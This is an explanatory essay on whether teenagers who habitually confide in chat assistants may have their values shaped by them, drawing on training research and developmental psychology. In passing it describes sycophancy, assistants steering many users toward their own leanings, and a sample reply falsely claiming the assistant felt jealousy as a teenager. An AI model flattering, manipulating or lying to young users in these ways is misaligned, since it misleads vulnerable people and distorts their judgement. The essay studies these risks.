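# Teenagers who confide in chat assistants, and how it may shape their values

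## The question and the terms it uses

A chat assistant is an AI program, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that can converse on almost any subject. Teenagers use these programs for schoolwork, and many also write to them about their feelings, families and plans. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that young Americans turn to chatbots when they feel stressed, lonely or anxious. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* reports that 19.2% of adolescents do so when sad, nervous or stressed, and that most of them do not tell their parents. Whether this habit could shape the values they grow up to hold is an open question. No known study has followed teenagers over time and measured both their confiding in assistants and their values, so any answer has to rely on evidence about parts of the process.

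In an invented case, a 15-year-old girl is in bed with her phone at 11:30 on a school night. Her parents dislike her closest friend and want the two to stop seeing each other. She asks an assistant whether she has to obey them. Her situation is an ordinary one. *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support* (Moore, Kelly and Dvir, 2026) opens with a girl awake at 2 a.m. over trouble with a friend.

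The assistant could reasonably reply that parents of a 15-year-old are entitled to set limits, and that she should keep to them while she argues her case. It might instead say that she is old enough to choose her own friends, or ask what her parents object to. Someone checking assistants for dangerous content would find no problem with any of these replies, but each implies something about how much say parents should have over a daughter's friendships, and families differ a good deal on that.

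She could have put the same question to a *companion app*, a conversational AI product sold for friendship, romance or role-play, such as Character.AI or Replika. The distinction depends on how companies sell a product, which may differ from how teenagers use it. Neugnot-Cerioli (2026) points out in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* that a general chatbot can become a companion in private. Writers also define the category differently. Scientific American's *How Are AI Chatbots Affecting Teen Development?* uses "AI companions" for chatbots designed for personal or emotionally supportive conversation, which could include more products than the definition above.

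*Habitual confiding* means repeatedly telling someone, or an assistant, about private feelings, conflicts or decisions. A girl who asks an assistant one question at bedtime is not confiding habitually, but she is if she comes back most evenings that month with the latest argument. The assistant is her *primary confidant* only if she turns to it with a personal matter before anyone else. If she has already told her aunt, she has at least heard two opinions. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) reports that teenagers describe chatbots as always available, anonymous, cheap and easier to reach than formal services, which helps explain the attraction of going to the assistant first.

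If the girl decides after some weeks that it would be all right to see her friend in secret on Saturday, she has made a *moral judgement*, a verdict on a particular act. A *value* is a lasting belief about what matters or how to live, such as that a person's friendships are her own business or that loyalty to family comes before private wishes. It guides judgement across many situations. A changed judgement is weaker evidence than a changed value, because she may have changed her mind for reasons that apply only to that Saturday. Researchers do not always distinguish the two. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) has "values" in its title, but the change that persisted for two weeks was in how people judged violations of norms.

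### How an assistant gets its manner and leanings

Developers build an assistant in stages. They first train a model on an enormous amount of text, which, according to *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), gives it a broad command of language and knowledge of the world. The model can then continue a passage in the voice of a strict grandfather or a rebellious cousin with equal ease. The next stage, post-training, turns it into an assistant that answers requests. People write example answers, and the developers adjust the model to imitate them. Then people compare pairs of the model's answers, and the developers adjust it again to make the preferred sort more likely. It matters who these people are. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that in one influential use of the method, the labellers were not representative and the data were almost entirely in English.

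Companies now shape their assistants' behaviour partly through written statements of the values they want them to have. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the character and values that Anthropic wants its assistant Claude to have. Anthropic uses the text directly in training, to generate practice material and to rank candidate answers, according to Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a similar document, the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents as a target to train toward. OpenAI concedes there that deciding what is "helpful and safe" involves value judgements that intelligence alone cannot settle, and that training can teach a model behaviour nobody intended. Outsiders have trouble checking how closely the finished product follows such a document. Shany,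 in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, objects that Anthropic's constitution gives little context on how it is used in training.

Finally, a company can attach standing instructions to a conversation, and the user may never see them. A business that builds on Claude can give it a different name and personality, within Anthropic's limits. OpenAI has extra rules for minors. Its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a version of ChatGPT that should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

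Rules like these govern an assistant's manner, which can vary while the advice stays the same. At a two-day workshop that Neugnot-Cerioli describes, people from AI companies, charities and universities drafted contrasting replies to a teenager whose best friend gets jealous of other friends. Both replies recommended talking when calm, in nearly the same words. The plainer one suggested turning to a trusted adult if the teenager felt stuck. The warmer one began with sympathy and a made-up claim that the assistant had gone through the same jealousy at the teenager's age. *Relational style* means writing as a friend in this way, with affection and promises of commitment. The exercise was a thought experiment and did not measure anyone's reaction, but *I am here for you* (2025) reports that the style appeals especially to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents.

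Two sets of experiments show how training examples can produce leanings. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the same models on different collections of example answers and tracked their positions on topics such as immigration and abortion. Training on real conversations with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, raised one model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, nearly all of it within the first tenth of the training run. Training on synthetic task instructions barely changed the same model's neutrality but raised its support for immigration by 0.15. Later training on comparisons between preferred and rejected answers rarely changed these positions much, because both answers in the usual data sets express similar values. The positions could move when the researchers built comparisons whose answers expressed different values.

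In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled the mixture of views in the training data. They took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They then built eleven training sets, raising one group's share of the examples from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The models' answers exaggerated the imbalance. If 70% of the training examples sided with one group, the model would typically side with that group in more than 70% of the answers that matched either group. Answers to questions that the training had not covered tilted in the same direction, but less. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed closer to the proportions in the data, but the tilt still followed the mixture.

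So an assistant can acquire a leaning its developer didn't intend, and examples on one question may shift its answers to another. It is harder to say how far this applies to the girl's question, because both teams mainly used models of eight billion parameters or fewer, which are small by commercial standards, and asked them about public controversies. Both teams use "values" to mean a model's positions on topics. These are closer to opinions than to a person's lasting beliefs, so "leaning" is the safer word for a program.

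Memory lets an assistant use what a teenager told it in earlier conversations. ChatGPT began to draw on all of a user's past conversations on 10 April 2025, as OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* announced. The feature started to reach free users that June, according to Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI. If the girl types in March that it has happened again, the reply may draw on the friend's name and the row in January. However, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the system selects what seems relevant and does not retain every detail, that users can delete what it has stored, and that a parent can manage memory settings on a linked teen account.

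A chatbot's memory may also put people off confiding in it. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants talked on two days with a chatbot that presented itself either as a stranger that forgets or as a companion that remembers. Those who started with emotional matters were more comfortable with the stranger, while those who started with facts enjoyed the companion more and had a stronger desire to continue. Perhaps memory makes confiding harder at first and easier later, but two sessions are too few to tell.

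### The argument in four links

The worry about values can then be put as a chain:

1. Teenagers confide in assistants habitually.
2. Confiding gives the listener influence over the person who confides.
3. The assistant's answers lean in some direction on matters of value.
4. The resulting change lasts.

The girl would keep coming back, and she would give the replies more weight because she had told the assistant so much. Over many months the replies would favour, say, personal choice over obedience. At twenty-five she would still hold that value and regard it as her own. Psychologists call it *internalisation* when a person comes to hold as their own a value they first met in others.

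Teenagers have always confided in people with opinions of their own. But an aunt who believes in obedience influences only a niece or two, and other teenagers have relatives with different views. A chat assistant with a leaning may bring the same one to a great many teenagers. Askell and colleagues write that because Claude talks with so many people at once, nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Anthropic requires users of its own Claude app to be over 18, but their document acknowledges that minors may still end up using Claude.

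The worry holds in full only if all four links hold for the same teenagers. If each link has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do, the whole chain has about a 41% chance. The 80% figure is made up to illustrate how a few fairly likely steps can lead to a doubtful conclusion.

Most research addresses one or two of the links. Surveys and saved conversations can show whether teenagers confide, and how often. Studies of families and friendships bear on whether people are influenced by those they confide in. Older research on television and other media bears on whether feeling attached can also lead to influence, and whether the effects last. Researchers test assistants' answers for leanings. Controlled experiments can measure influence directly, and following up with participants later gives some evidence of how long it lasts. The experiment on judging norm violations did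 both, but it used a chatbot meant to persuade, and two weeks is only a small part of adolescence.

If any link fails, the conclusion is weaker but may still hold. An assistant might, for instance, have no settled view on obedience and agree with each teenager, a tendency that researchers call *sycophancy*. It would agree with the girl who resents her parents, and also with a dutiful girl who thinks the opposite. The values of a whole generation would not shift in one direction, but both girls might become more fixed in what they already thought. Confiding in an assistant could also matter regardless of what it says. Neugnot-Cerioli argues that adolescents learn from disagreement, embarrassment and rejection among real people, and that an agreeable, always available assistant can reduce their exposure to these experiences.

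### The hopeful version

The same evening could go well. The assistant might ask what her parents have against the friend, and the girl might realise she does not know. It might help her plan how to ask them without shouting, or play her mother while she practises. A boy from a devout family might find words for a doubt he has had for a year, and then take it to someone he trusts. Neugnot-Cerioli allows that AI can make it easier to seek information, rehearse difficult conversations and articulate concerns, especially for teenagers who struggle to reach trusted support. The psychologist who wrote the Scientific American article, a member of an American Psychological Association expert panel, expects both benefits and harms, depending on how companies design the products and how teenagers use them.

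This hope depends on less than the worry does, because one well-rehearsed talk with a mother can do good even if the assistant has no lasting influence on the girl. A larger hope, that assistants could make teenagers better at moral reasoning, depends on lasting influence, so evidence that the effects fade within weeks would count against both that hope and the worry.

Much may also depend on how far the assistant leaves the thinking to the teenager. Neugnot-Cerioli cites a field experiment in which high-school students practised mathematics with a tutor built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Their practice results improved, but students who had used an ordinary chat version did worse once the researchers took it away. A version that gave hints reduced this loss. A quarrel over a friend is very different from mathematics, but there too an assistant can either give the girl a verdict or ask for hers.

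## How teenagers come to hold values

Psychologists developed their main theories of how young people acquire values before chat assistants existed, with parents, teachers and friends in mind. Applying these theories to assistants is extrapolation, but it yields predictions specific enough for evidence to refute. The predictions mostly concern two steps in the argument: whether confiding in a listener gives that listener influence, and whether a change in values lasts.

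### Exploring and committing

The psychoanalyst Erik Erikson described life as a series of developmental tasks. In his scheme the task of adolescence is to form an identity, a settled sense of who one is and what one stands for. In the 1960s the psychologist James Marcia made this measurable by asking two things about a young person. Has she explored alternatives in matters such as religion, politics and work? And has she committed herself to any of them? The answers give four *identity statuses*:

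- *Diffusion*: she has no commitments and is not looking for any.
- *Foreclosure*: she has committed herself without exploring, often to what her parents believe.
- *Moratorium*: she is exploring and has not yet committed herself.
- *Achievement*: she has explored and then committed herself.

A boy from a devout family who has never questioned his faith is in foreclosure. If doubts lead him to read about other religions, he enters moratorium. He reaches achievement when he settles on a belief, which may well be his original one. People do not always move in this order. Some who have already explored are later classified as being in foreclosure, which is a problem for the scheme because it defines foreclosure by a lack of exploration. Many people are still working out their beliefs in young adulthood.

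An assistant could make exploring easier. The boy can ask what Quakers, Muslims and atheists would make of his doubt without telling anyone at home or school. That privacy matters because, as *Loneliness in adolescence* notes, childhood friendships may break up when values diverge. But the same paper describes *ruminative exploration*, a state of self-absorption and indecision that a wide choice of identities can bring on and that is strongly associated with loneliness. An assistant that will discuss the same doubt every night for a year might worsen this state.

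The boy could also ask the assistant what he should believe and adopt its answer. That would be foreclosure again, with the assistant's leanings replacing his parents' faith, though it might feel like independence to him. The risk is plausible if, as Neugnot-Cerioli writes, the drive for autonomy develops faster than critical judgement at this age. Marcia's scheme therefore suggests that an assistant will produce commitments without exploration if it gives verdicts, and more exploration if it sets out alternatives. Teenagers who have no commitments yet should be the easiest to influence.

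### Understanding a message and accepting it

In *Impact of Parental Discipline Methods on the Child's Internalization of Values*, Grusec and Goodnow (1994) argued that a child must first perceive her parents' message accurately, and then accepts or rejects it. In their model, she is more likely to accept it if her parents' conduct seems appropriate, if she wants to agree with them, and if the value feels like something she arrived at herself. Earlier psychologists had given the child a smaller role. They argued that the method of discipline decides whether she internalises a rule, and that parents who reason succeed better than parents who use their power.

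The girl whose parents dislike her friend could misunderstand their message or reject it. Her mother may be trying to say that she is afraid of what happens at the friend's house, while the girl hears that her mother doesn't trust her. Or the girl may understand the message but reject it because her brother can see whomever he likes, so the rule seems unfair to her.

Warmth should help with acceptance, since a child has more reason to want to agree with someone she feels close to. *Parenting Styles, Internalization of Values and Self-Esteem* compared just over 2,000 adolescents in Spain, Portugal and Brazil. Those with warm parents, whether strict or lenient, gave higher priority than the others to caring about people and to security, conformity and tradition. This fits the model loosely, but the researchers did not follow the families over time, and parents may find it easier to be warm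 to a considerate teenager.

*One way or another…or both* (Maratia and Crocetti, 2024) provides stronger evidence because it is based on two surveys, a year apart, of 809 adolescents in Italy and many of their parents. Fathers' attitudes to policies on integrating migrants predicted their children's attitudes a year later, and more strongly when the adolescents reported a lot of support from their fathers. Mothers' attitudes did not predict their children's, which is hard to explain if teenagers simply adopt the attitudes of parents they feel close to.

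An assistant has some advantages in this model. It can rephrase a point until the girl understands it, it doesn't favour her brother, and its questions can make her feel that she reached the conclusion herself. But she has less reason to want its approval than her mother's, unless it writes in the relational style that *I am here for you* found appealing to vulnerable adolescents. Under this model, an assistant should have the most influence over teenagers who understand its recommendations and think them fair.

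An assistant might favour personal choice a little in each of hundreds of replies without ever stating that leaning. If the girl absorbed the leaning without noticing, she would have skipped the step of perceiving a message, and the model would not explain how she came to hold it. The assistant might also explain her mother's fear to her better than her mother did, in which case confiding in it would strengthen her parents' influence.

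### Holding a value for one's own reasons

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, the psychologists who developed *self-determination theory*, described a range of motives for acting on a value, from outside pressure to holding the value as one's own. A girl may come home by ten because her parents will otherwise take her phone, because she would feel guilty if she didn't, because she sees the point of the rule, or because keeping her word matters to her generally. The theory predicts that the closer her motive is to the last of these, the longer she will keep to the rule, even without supervision.

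Most research of this kind concerns people who have some power over the child. For example, *Does the apple fall far from the tree?*, by Ferber, Bradshaw and colleagues, pooled studies linking parental factors to children's intrinsic goals, such as close relationships, and extrinsic goals, such as money or fame. A chat assistant cannot punish a teenager. On this theory, the values she takes from it should last longer because she adopts them without fear of punishment.

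If a companion app writes as though a teenager has hurt its feelings, guilt could lead her to adopt a view so as not to disappoint it. The theory predicts that such a view would fade once she stopped using the app. Researchers could test this by comparing views that teenagers adopted for reasons they can give in their own words with views they adopted to please the program. Sycophancy would make the results harder to interpret. If an assistant praises a teenager's reasons as soon as she offers them, she may feel strongly that the view is her own without having reflected on it much, and it is unclear whether that feeling or the reflection makes a value last.

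### Whose decision it is

*Social domain theory*, which the psychologists Elliot Turiel and Judith Smetana developed, starts from the observation that teenagers do not accept or reject parental authority wholesale. They distinguish between kinds of issue:

- *Moral* issues concern harm, fairness and rights, such as hitting a sibling.
- *Conventional* issues concern agreed ways of behaving, such as how to address a grandparent.
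- *Prudential* issues concern the teenager's own safety and health, such as drinking.
- *Personal* issues concern only the teenager, such as what music she likes.

According to Smetana, Campione-Barr and Tilton-Weaver (2024), in *Parenting and Adolescent Information Management from the Social-Cognitive Domain Theory Perspective*, parents can legitimately regulate moral, conventional and prudential issues, while young people see personal issues as theirs to decide and as essential to their autonomy and identity. The chapter also discusses how these beliefs change with age, vary between cultures and differ between parents and adolescents.

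In many family quarrels, parents and teenagers disagree about what kind of issue they are dealing with. A girl may consider her friendships a personal matter, while her parents, if they believe a friend drinks, consider that friendship a prudential one, meaning that it affects her safety. The quarrel need not be about obedience in general, since she may fully accept that her parents can forbid her to drink.

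An assistant can take a side in a dispute between a teenager and her parents without mentioning obedience. Telling her that her friendships are up to her treats them as a personal matter, while asking how she and a friend get home at night treats them as a prudential one, concerned with her safety. Over many conversations, the first kind of response could enlarge the part of her life that she considers outside her parents' authority, and the second could keep it small. Social domain theory therefore predicts that an assistant will mainly influence her views on disputed matters such as friends, dating and privacy, and will have much less effect on her views about theft or cruelty. It also predicts that she will resent an assistant that lays down rules about her clothes, as she would resent her parents for doing so.

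### How closely children resemble their parents

Children's values resemble those of the parents they live with only moderately, which suggests that values don't pass easily from one person to another. Degner and Dalege (2013), in *The apple does not fall far from the tree, or does it?*, pooled 131 studies of more than 45,000 parent–child pairs and found a medium-sized correlation between parents' and children's attitudes to other social groups. A medium correlation is conventionally about 0.3, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Squaring 0.3 means that about 9% of the differences in children's attitudes are associated with differences in their parents' attitudes.

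*Intergenerational Transmission of Work Values* (Cemalcilar, Secinti and Sumer, 2018) found, across 30 studies from 11 countries, that parents have a moderate effect on their children's values about work, such as how much a career should matter. *Facilitators of intergenerational similarity* (Meeusen and Boonen), a study of 1,943 Belgian families, reports that parents and children are less alike in their political attitudes than researchers first thought.

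The figure can be far lower. *Personal values and involvement in problem behaviors among Bahamian early adolescents* compared the broad values of 647 young people with those of their parents. The few significant correlations were between −0.14 and 0.12, and none linked the same value in parent and child. For instance, parents who cared more about security and tradition had daughters who cared slightly less about success and power but did not detectably care more about tradition.

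A correlation doesn't show who influenced whom, and teenagers also change their parents' minds. Questioning both generations more than once can help show whether a parent's earlier attitude predicts a later change in the child, or the reverse. In the Italian families, fathers influenced their children overall, but the influence went both ways where fathers were left-wing and politically engaged. Most of the earlier work that Maratia and Crocetti review found that parents influence children more than children influence parents, perhaps because parents' attitudes are more settled.

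Psychologists expect friends and classmates to gain influence as teenagers get older. The studies of work values offer some support for this, since children's resemblance to their fathers declined with age. But Maratia and Crocetti cite a study that followed adolescents over time, measured the influence of parents and classmates together, and found that classmates had an effect while parents' influence remained significant. Peers seem to add to parents' influence rather than replace it.

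These results don't clearly support either side of the argument about assistants. Teenagers moderately resemble their parents after fifteen years of living with them, so it would be surprising if they strongly resembled a program after a few months of typing to it. But the results also leave most of the differences among teenagers unexplained, and other people, or programs, could account for some of them. Most of the larger studies measured attitudes to groups, politics or work, which are narrower than values in the sense used here.

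### How long values last

Much of the research on lasting change in values uses a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. He sorted values into ten kinds, or nineteen in a later version, that people everywhere recognise but rank differently. Researchers measure *rank-order stability*, the correlation between people's scores on one value at two times. The correlation is high if the teenagers who care most about tradition at 15 are still the ones who care most about it at 18.

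Teenagers' values are moderately stable between 15 and 18. Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues (2026), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, surveyed 465 students four times between those ages. The correlation between students' scores for a value at 15 and at 18 ranged from 0.30 to 0.56. If scores follow a bell curve, 0.30 means that about 60% of the students in the top half for a value at 15 were still there at 18, and 0.56 means about 69%. Chance alone would give 50%.

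The least stable value was freedom to decide one's own actions, and the most stable was following rules. If an assistant favoured choice over obedience when answering the girl's question, it would put pressure on one value that changes a good deal at this age and another that changes less.

Stability is higher in young adults. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, 2016) followed 270 people who were 20 to 28 years old at the start. Stability averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. The difference from the teenagers is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the teenage study divided values more finely, into nineteen, and narrow scales tend to be noisier.

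*Stability and change of basic personal values in early adolescence* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) corrected for measurement error and found value stability of 0.39 to 0.77 over two years in an even younger group. Three-quarters of the participants kept their values in almost the same order, and only about one in twenty reordered them drastically. However, *Value development during adolescence*, which surveyed 520 Jewish and Arab Israelis once a year from about age 14, did find that values became more stable as participants grew older.

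This pattern broadly fits the *impressionable years hypothesis*, which holds that people's basic attitudes are most open to change in late adolescence and early adulthood and then settle. Young people might change more because more happens to them, such as leaving home, starting work and meeting new people, or because they give more weight to the same piece of news. *Opening "Openness to Change"* tried to separate these two explanations by looking at Watergate, the scandal that brought down President Nixon in 1974, which Americans of all ages witnessed. Its results support the view that young people are more sensitive to the same event. For assistants, this would mean that the same amount of confiding changes a 17-year-old's attitudes more than a 45-year-old's.

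The claim that values then settle has less support. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) followed 242 German peace activists and sympathisers from an average age of 28 to 46. They attribute about 45% of the variation in values to change within the same person. That probably overstates real development, since steady individual trends explained only around 5% and much of the rest could be passing fluctuation or error. But they also found that values in a representative German sample kept changing up to about the age of 40, though more slowly than in youth. According to Smallenbroek and colleagues, *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, a 12-year Dutch panel study, also found change in every generation, with the most in the youngest.

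This evidence both strengthens and weakens the case for the fourth link, because if an assistant can shift a value at 16, a flatmate, a job or a baby can shift it again at 26. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* found that values people rate as highly important are much more stable than those they rate lower. So a change is more likely to last if the girl comes to regard her independence as one of the most important things in her life than if she only comes to value it a little more.

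### One voice among many

One reason to doubt that an assistant matters much is that so many other things form a teenager's values, including genes. Researchers estimate *heritability*, the share of the differences between people that goes with genetic differences, by checking how much more alike identical twins are than fraternal ones. *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics* puts it at around 50% for psychological traits. *The winding roads to adulthood*, a twin study of young adults, found an average of 34% across a range of traits and behaviours, and 53% for concern about the environment, which is close to a value.

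Family, school and friends all help shape the rest. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* examined twins and their families. Parents passed on authoritarianism, a readiness to submit to authority and convention, partly through the environment they provided, but they passed on hardly any of their preference for hierarchy between social groups that way. Differences in authoritarianism grew with age, mainly because of surroundings that twins share with each other but not with their other siblings, which might include a school year and friends. Siblings matter too. In *And What About Siblings?* (2018), a study of 362 sibling pairs, older siblings' attitudes to immigrants and to social hierarchy predicted those of the younger ones. With so many other influences on teenagers, an assistant's influence seems minor.

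However, twin studies and parent–child correlations measure differences between people, so they cannot detect an influence that affects everyone equally. Height is highly heritable, yet average height has risen greatly in many countries as diets improved. Similarly, if one assistant nudged most teenagers slightly towards valuing personal choice, the average could move without any change in heritability. The objection is therefore stronger evidence that an assistant will not make one girl very different from her classmates than that it will not change them all.

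A second reply is that the assistant may displace other people she talks to. Suppose the girl discusses her friend with five people and gives each the same weight. If she adds an assistant and weighs it equally, it has a sixth of the influence. If she then stops talking to three of the five people, its share doubles to a third, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

The psychologist Thao Ha and her co-authors, two of them high-school students, call this substitution "relational displacement". According to ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows*, they worry, much as Neugnot-Cerioli does, that teenagers lose practice with real people. This concern is more about relationship skills than values, and their article argues for it but doesn't test it.

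There is a little evidence on which young people are likely to turn to AI in place of people. On a panel in the Center for the Developing Adolescent's *Adolescence, AI, and the Future of Authentic Human Connection* (2026), the researcher Alison Lee described a survey in which the number of friends and helpful adults respondents had mattered less than whether they felt able to be open with them. She and her colleagues had expected the most isolated to be the most likely to turn to AI. A girl with two parents, an aunt and a dozen friends might still get only the assistant's opinion on what troubles her most. But if she had never felt able to tell the others, the assistant has not replaced anyone, and it may be the only place she talks about the problem.

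The table shows what each account predicts about teenagers who confide in assistants. If a prediction turns out to be wrong, the account behind it might still be right about families.

| Account | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity statuses | Assistants that give verdicts produce commitment without exploration; those that offer alternatives produce more exploration | Both kinds of assistant lead to equal exploration |
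| Grusec and Goodnow's model | Teenagers move towards an assistant's view if they understand it and think it fair | Those who misunderstand it or think it unfair move just as far |
| Self-determination theory | Views that teenagers hold for their own reasons outlast views they adopt to please the assistant | Both fade at the same rate |
| Social domain theory | Influence appears mainly in disputed matters such as friends and privacy | Views on plainly moral matters shift as much |
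| Impressionable years hypothesis | The same amount of confiding changes older teenagers more than middle-aged adults | Both groups change equally |
| Displacement | Influence is greater where teenagers have stopped confiding in people | Influence is the same whether or not they still do |

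## What confiding does in families and friendships

A teenager who confides a problem also chooses who can respond to it. Suppose a girl and her friend are driven home by the friend's older brother after he has been drinking. If the girl tells her mother, she can offer to collect her next time, forbid her to go again or ring the brother's parents. Another friend can do less, though she may know what the brother is like, and a chat assistant can only reply.

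Research on confiding in families and friendships offers mostly indirect evidence on the second link in the argument, whether confiding gives the listener influence. This is because researchers have usually measured what teenagers tell people and how they fare afterwards, but seldom whether they come to share the listener's values.

### How parents find out

Psychologists long advised parents to keep track of their teenagers, because teenagers whose parents did so seemed to get into less trouble. The advice reached television advertisements, in which a parent said, "My kid doesn't smoke. How do I know? I ask!" But Tilton-Weaver and Marshall recount in *A Historical Overview of the Field* that most of the studies behind this advice measured how much parents knew, not what they did to find out. A mother may know where her daughter was on Saturday because she checked or because her daughter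 told her.

Stattin and Kerr (2000), in *Parental Monitoring*, studied 703 14-year-olds in central Sweden and their parents. They compared what the teenagers told their parents with the parents' own efforts to find out, such as asking questions and setting rules. Parents' knowledge came mainly from what their children told them. What teenagers told their parents was also more closely linked to delinquency than the parents' efforts were. Teenagers who told their parents more broke fewer rules and had less contact with the police. The results held for boys and girls, in both parents' and children's answers, and whether or not a child was already in trouble.

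Later work supports the main finding but limits what can be concluded from it. Liu, Chen and Brown (2019), in *Do Parenting Practices and Child Disclosure Predict Parental Knowledge?*, pooled 32 studies, 25 of which had figures on telling from almost 27,000 adolescents. Teenagers' telling predicted parents' knowledge better than parents' asking or rules did, but not better than parents' warmth. The link between telling and knowledge was weaker in the few studies that followed families over time, where warmth was the best predictor. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall also argue that Stattin and Kerr were wrong to call the telling voluntary, since only one of their questions was about whether teenagers wanted to tell. Some teenagers may have told their parents things under pressure.

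A stronger test compares each family with itself over time. Kapetanovic, Boele and Skoog (2019), in *Parent-Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Delinquency*, surveyed 1,515 Swedish adolescents three times between the ages of about 13 and 16. When teenagers told their parents more than they usually did, they tended to commit fewer offences the following year. Telling parents one standard deviation more predicted a fall in delinquency of 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations. Stricter rules predicted a fall of only about 0.06, and parents asking more questions predicted no fall. An earlier study of the same kind found no effect of telling a year later, but it had only 309 participants.

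We would expect this if confiding gives parents a chance to guide their children. But it is weak evidence about values, because a girl can stop shoplifting without coming to believe that stealing is wrong. Offending also influenced confiding, as teenagers who committed more offences than they usually did told their parents less the following year.

Monitoring may also influence teenagers when their parents learn nothing from it. In *Is parental monitoring just a way to acquire knowledge?*, Aks, Schwarz-Torres and colleagues (2025) accept that most of what parents know comes from their children, but argue that monitoring is more than a way to gather information. They found three studies that tested this. Where they could calculate a share, parents' knowledge accounted for only 6% to 34% of the link between monitoring and how teenagers fared. These percentages are rough, because only one of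 the three studies measured monitoring first, then knowledge, then outcomes. They give the example of a parent who turns on location tracking but never looks at it. The teenager may still avoid certain places because the parent could look. Similarly, a girl who tells everything to an assistant and nothing to her mother may still think of what her mother would ask when someone offers her a lift.

### Telling, withholding and lying

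Researchers distinguish several things the girl might do when she gets home. Telling her mother where she was and who else was there is *routine disclosure*. Admitting that she was frightened in the car is *intimate disclosure*, which concerns private thoughts and feelings. Leaving out the brother's drinking is keeping a secret, and claiming that his mother drove is lying. She can do several of these in one conversation. *The Role of Self-Disclosure and Secrecy in Adolescent–Parent Relationships* (2024) notes that parents and teenagers may disagree about what is routine and what is private.

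The distinction matters for chat assistants because what teenagers confide is mostly intimate, while the studies of parents' knowledge mainly asked about whereabouts, friends and free time. A girl could tell her mother everything she does on Saturdays and still confide her fears to someone else.

Teenagers tell their parents less as they get older, but the change is small. *The development of parental monitoring during adolescence* pooled 31 studies that followed young people over time. The amount they told their parents fell by 0.15 standard deviations, and secrecy rose by 0.19. If scores follow a bell curve, about 56% of teenagers at the start of a study told their parents more than the average teenager did at the end, and about 58% were less secretive. The analysis did not cover lying separately, so it is unclear whether lying also becomes more common. Older teenagers also confide more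 widely. In American research that Tilton-Weaver and Marshall describe, the youngest adolescents told their mothers more than their siblings, while the oldest told both equally.

Culture affects what teenagers can say and to whom. *The Role of Self-Disclosure and Secrecy in Adolescent–Parent Relationships* cites a Turkish proverb, "Fathers are always the last to know", and suggests that in strongly hierarchical families, talking about subjects such as sex can seem to compromise the father's position. People who put the family's interests before the individual's may also disclose more indirectly, through gestures or time spent together. A girl from such a family might sit in the kitchen with her grandmother until her grandmother notices that something is wrong. An assistant that receives only typed words would miss this, so she would have to be more explicit with it than she is at home.

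Teenagers in different countries may stop talking to their parents for similar reasons. Selçuk, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *A Longitudinal Study of Parental Solicitation, Rule-Setting, and Psychological Control*, followed 1,215 adolescents in eight countries from age 13 to 16. They expected teenagers in Italy, Sweden and the United States to find parents' questions and rules more controlling than teenagers in Colombia, Jordan, Kenya, the Philippines and Thailand would, but found no such difference. In both groups, teenagers who felt at 15 that their parents controlled them too much told their parents less at 16. However, dividing eight countries into two groups hides a lot of variation, and most countries contributed only 100 to 130 families, usually from one area.

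### How one response affects the next disclosure

People hold back if they expect the listener to judge them, try to change them or pay no attention. *The Role of Self-Disclosure and Secrecy in Adolescent–Parent Relationships* describes a diary study in which adolescents told their mothers more on days when their mothers seemed more responsive to them than usual. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall report that, in Swedish studies, angry reactions do not seem to help.

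Over years, parents' questions and teenagers' confiding can reinforce each other. In the families that Kapetanovic and colleagues followed, teenagers whose parents asked more than usual told them more the next year, and parents whose children told them more then asked more. The effects were modest, between 0.11 and 0.17 standard deviations, but they could accumulate. Confiding can also decline in the same way, if a girl gives shorter answers and her mother gradually stops asking.

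Teenagers do not always tell their parents more when asked, partly because they resent questions about matters they regard as their own business. Selçuk and colleagues found that parents' questions predicted more disclosure only when items about secrecy were left out of the measure. *The Swedish longitudinal Gothenland Millennium Cohort for studying wellbeing from early adolescence* reports that parents' questions can make matters worse for adventurous teenagers and for those who get on badly with their parents.

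*Psychological control*, using guilt or coldness to make a child think or behave as the parent wants, more consistently deters teenagers from confiding in their parents. Selçuk and colleagues found that teenagers who reported more of it at 13 felt more overcontrolled at 15 and told their parents less at 16. The effect of psychological control through this feeling was tiny, at 0.01 standard deviations, perhaps partly because the measure of feeling overcontrolled was not very reliable.

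If the girl's mother shouts at her about the car, the girl learns that confiding in her mother can get her into trouble. The assistant then becomes more attractive by comparison, even if its replies haven't improved.

### Friends as confidants

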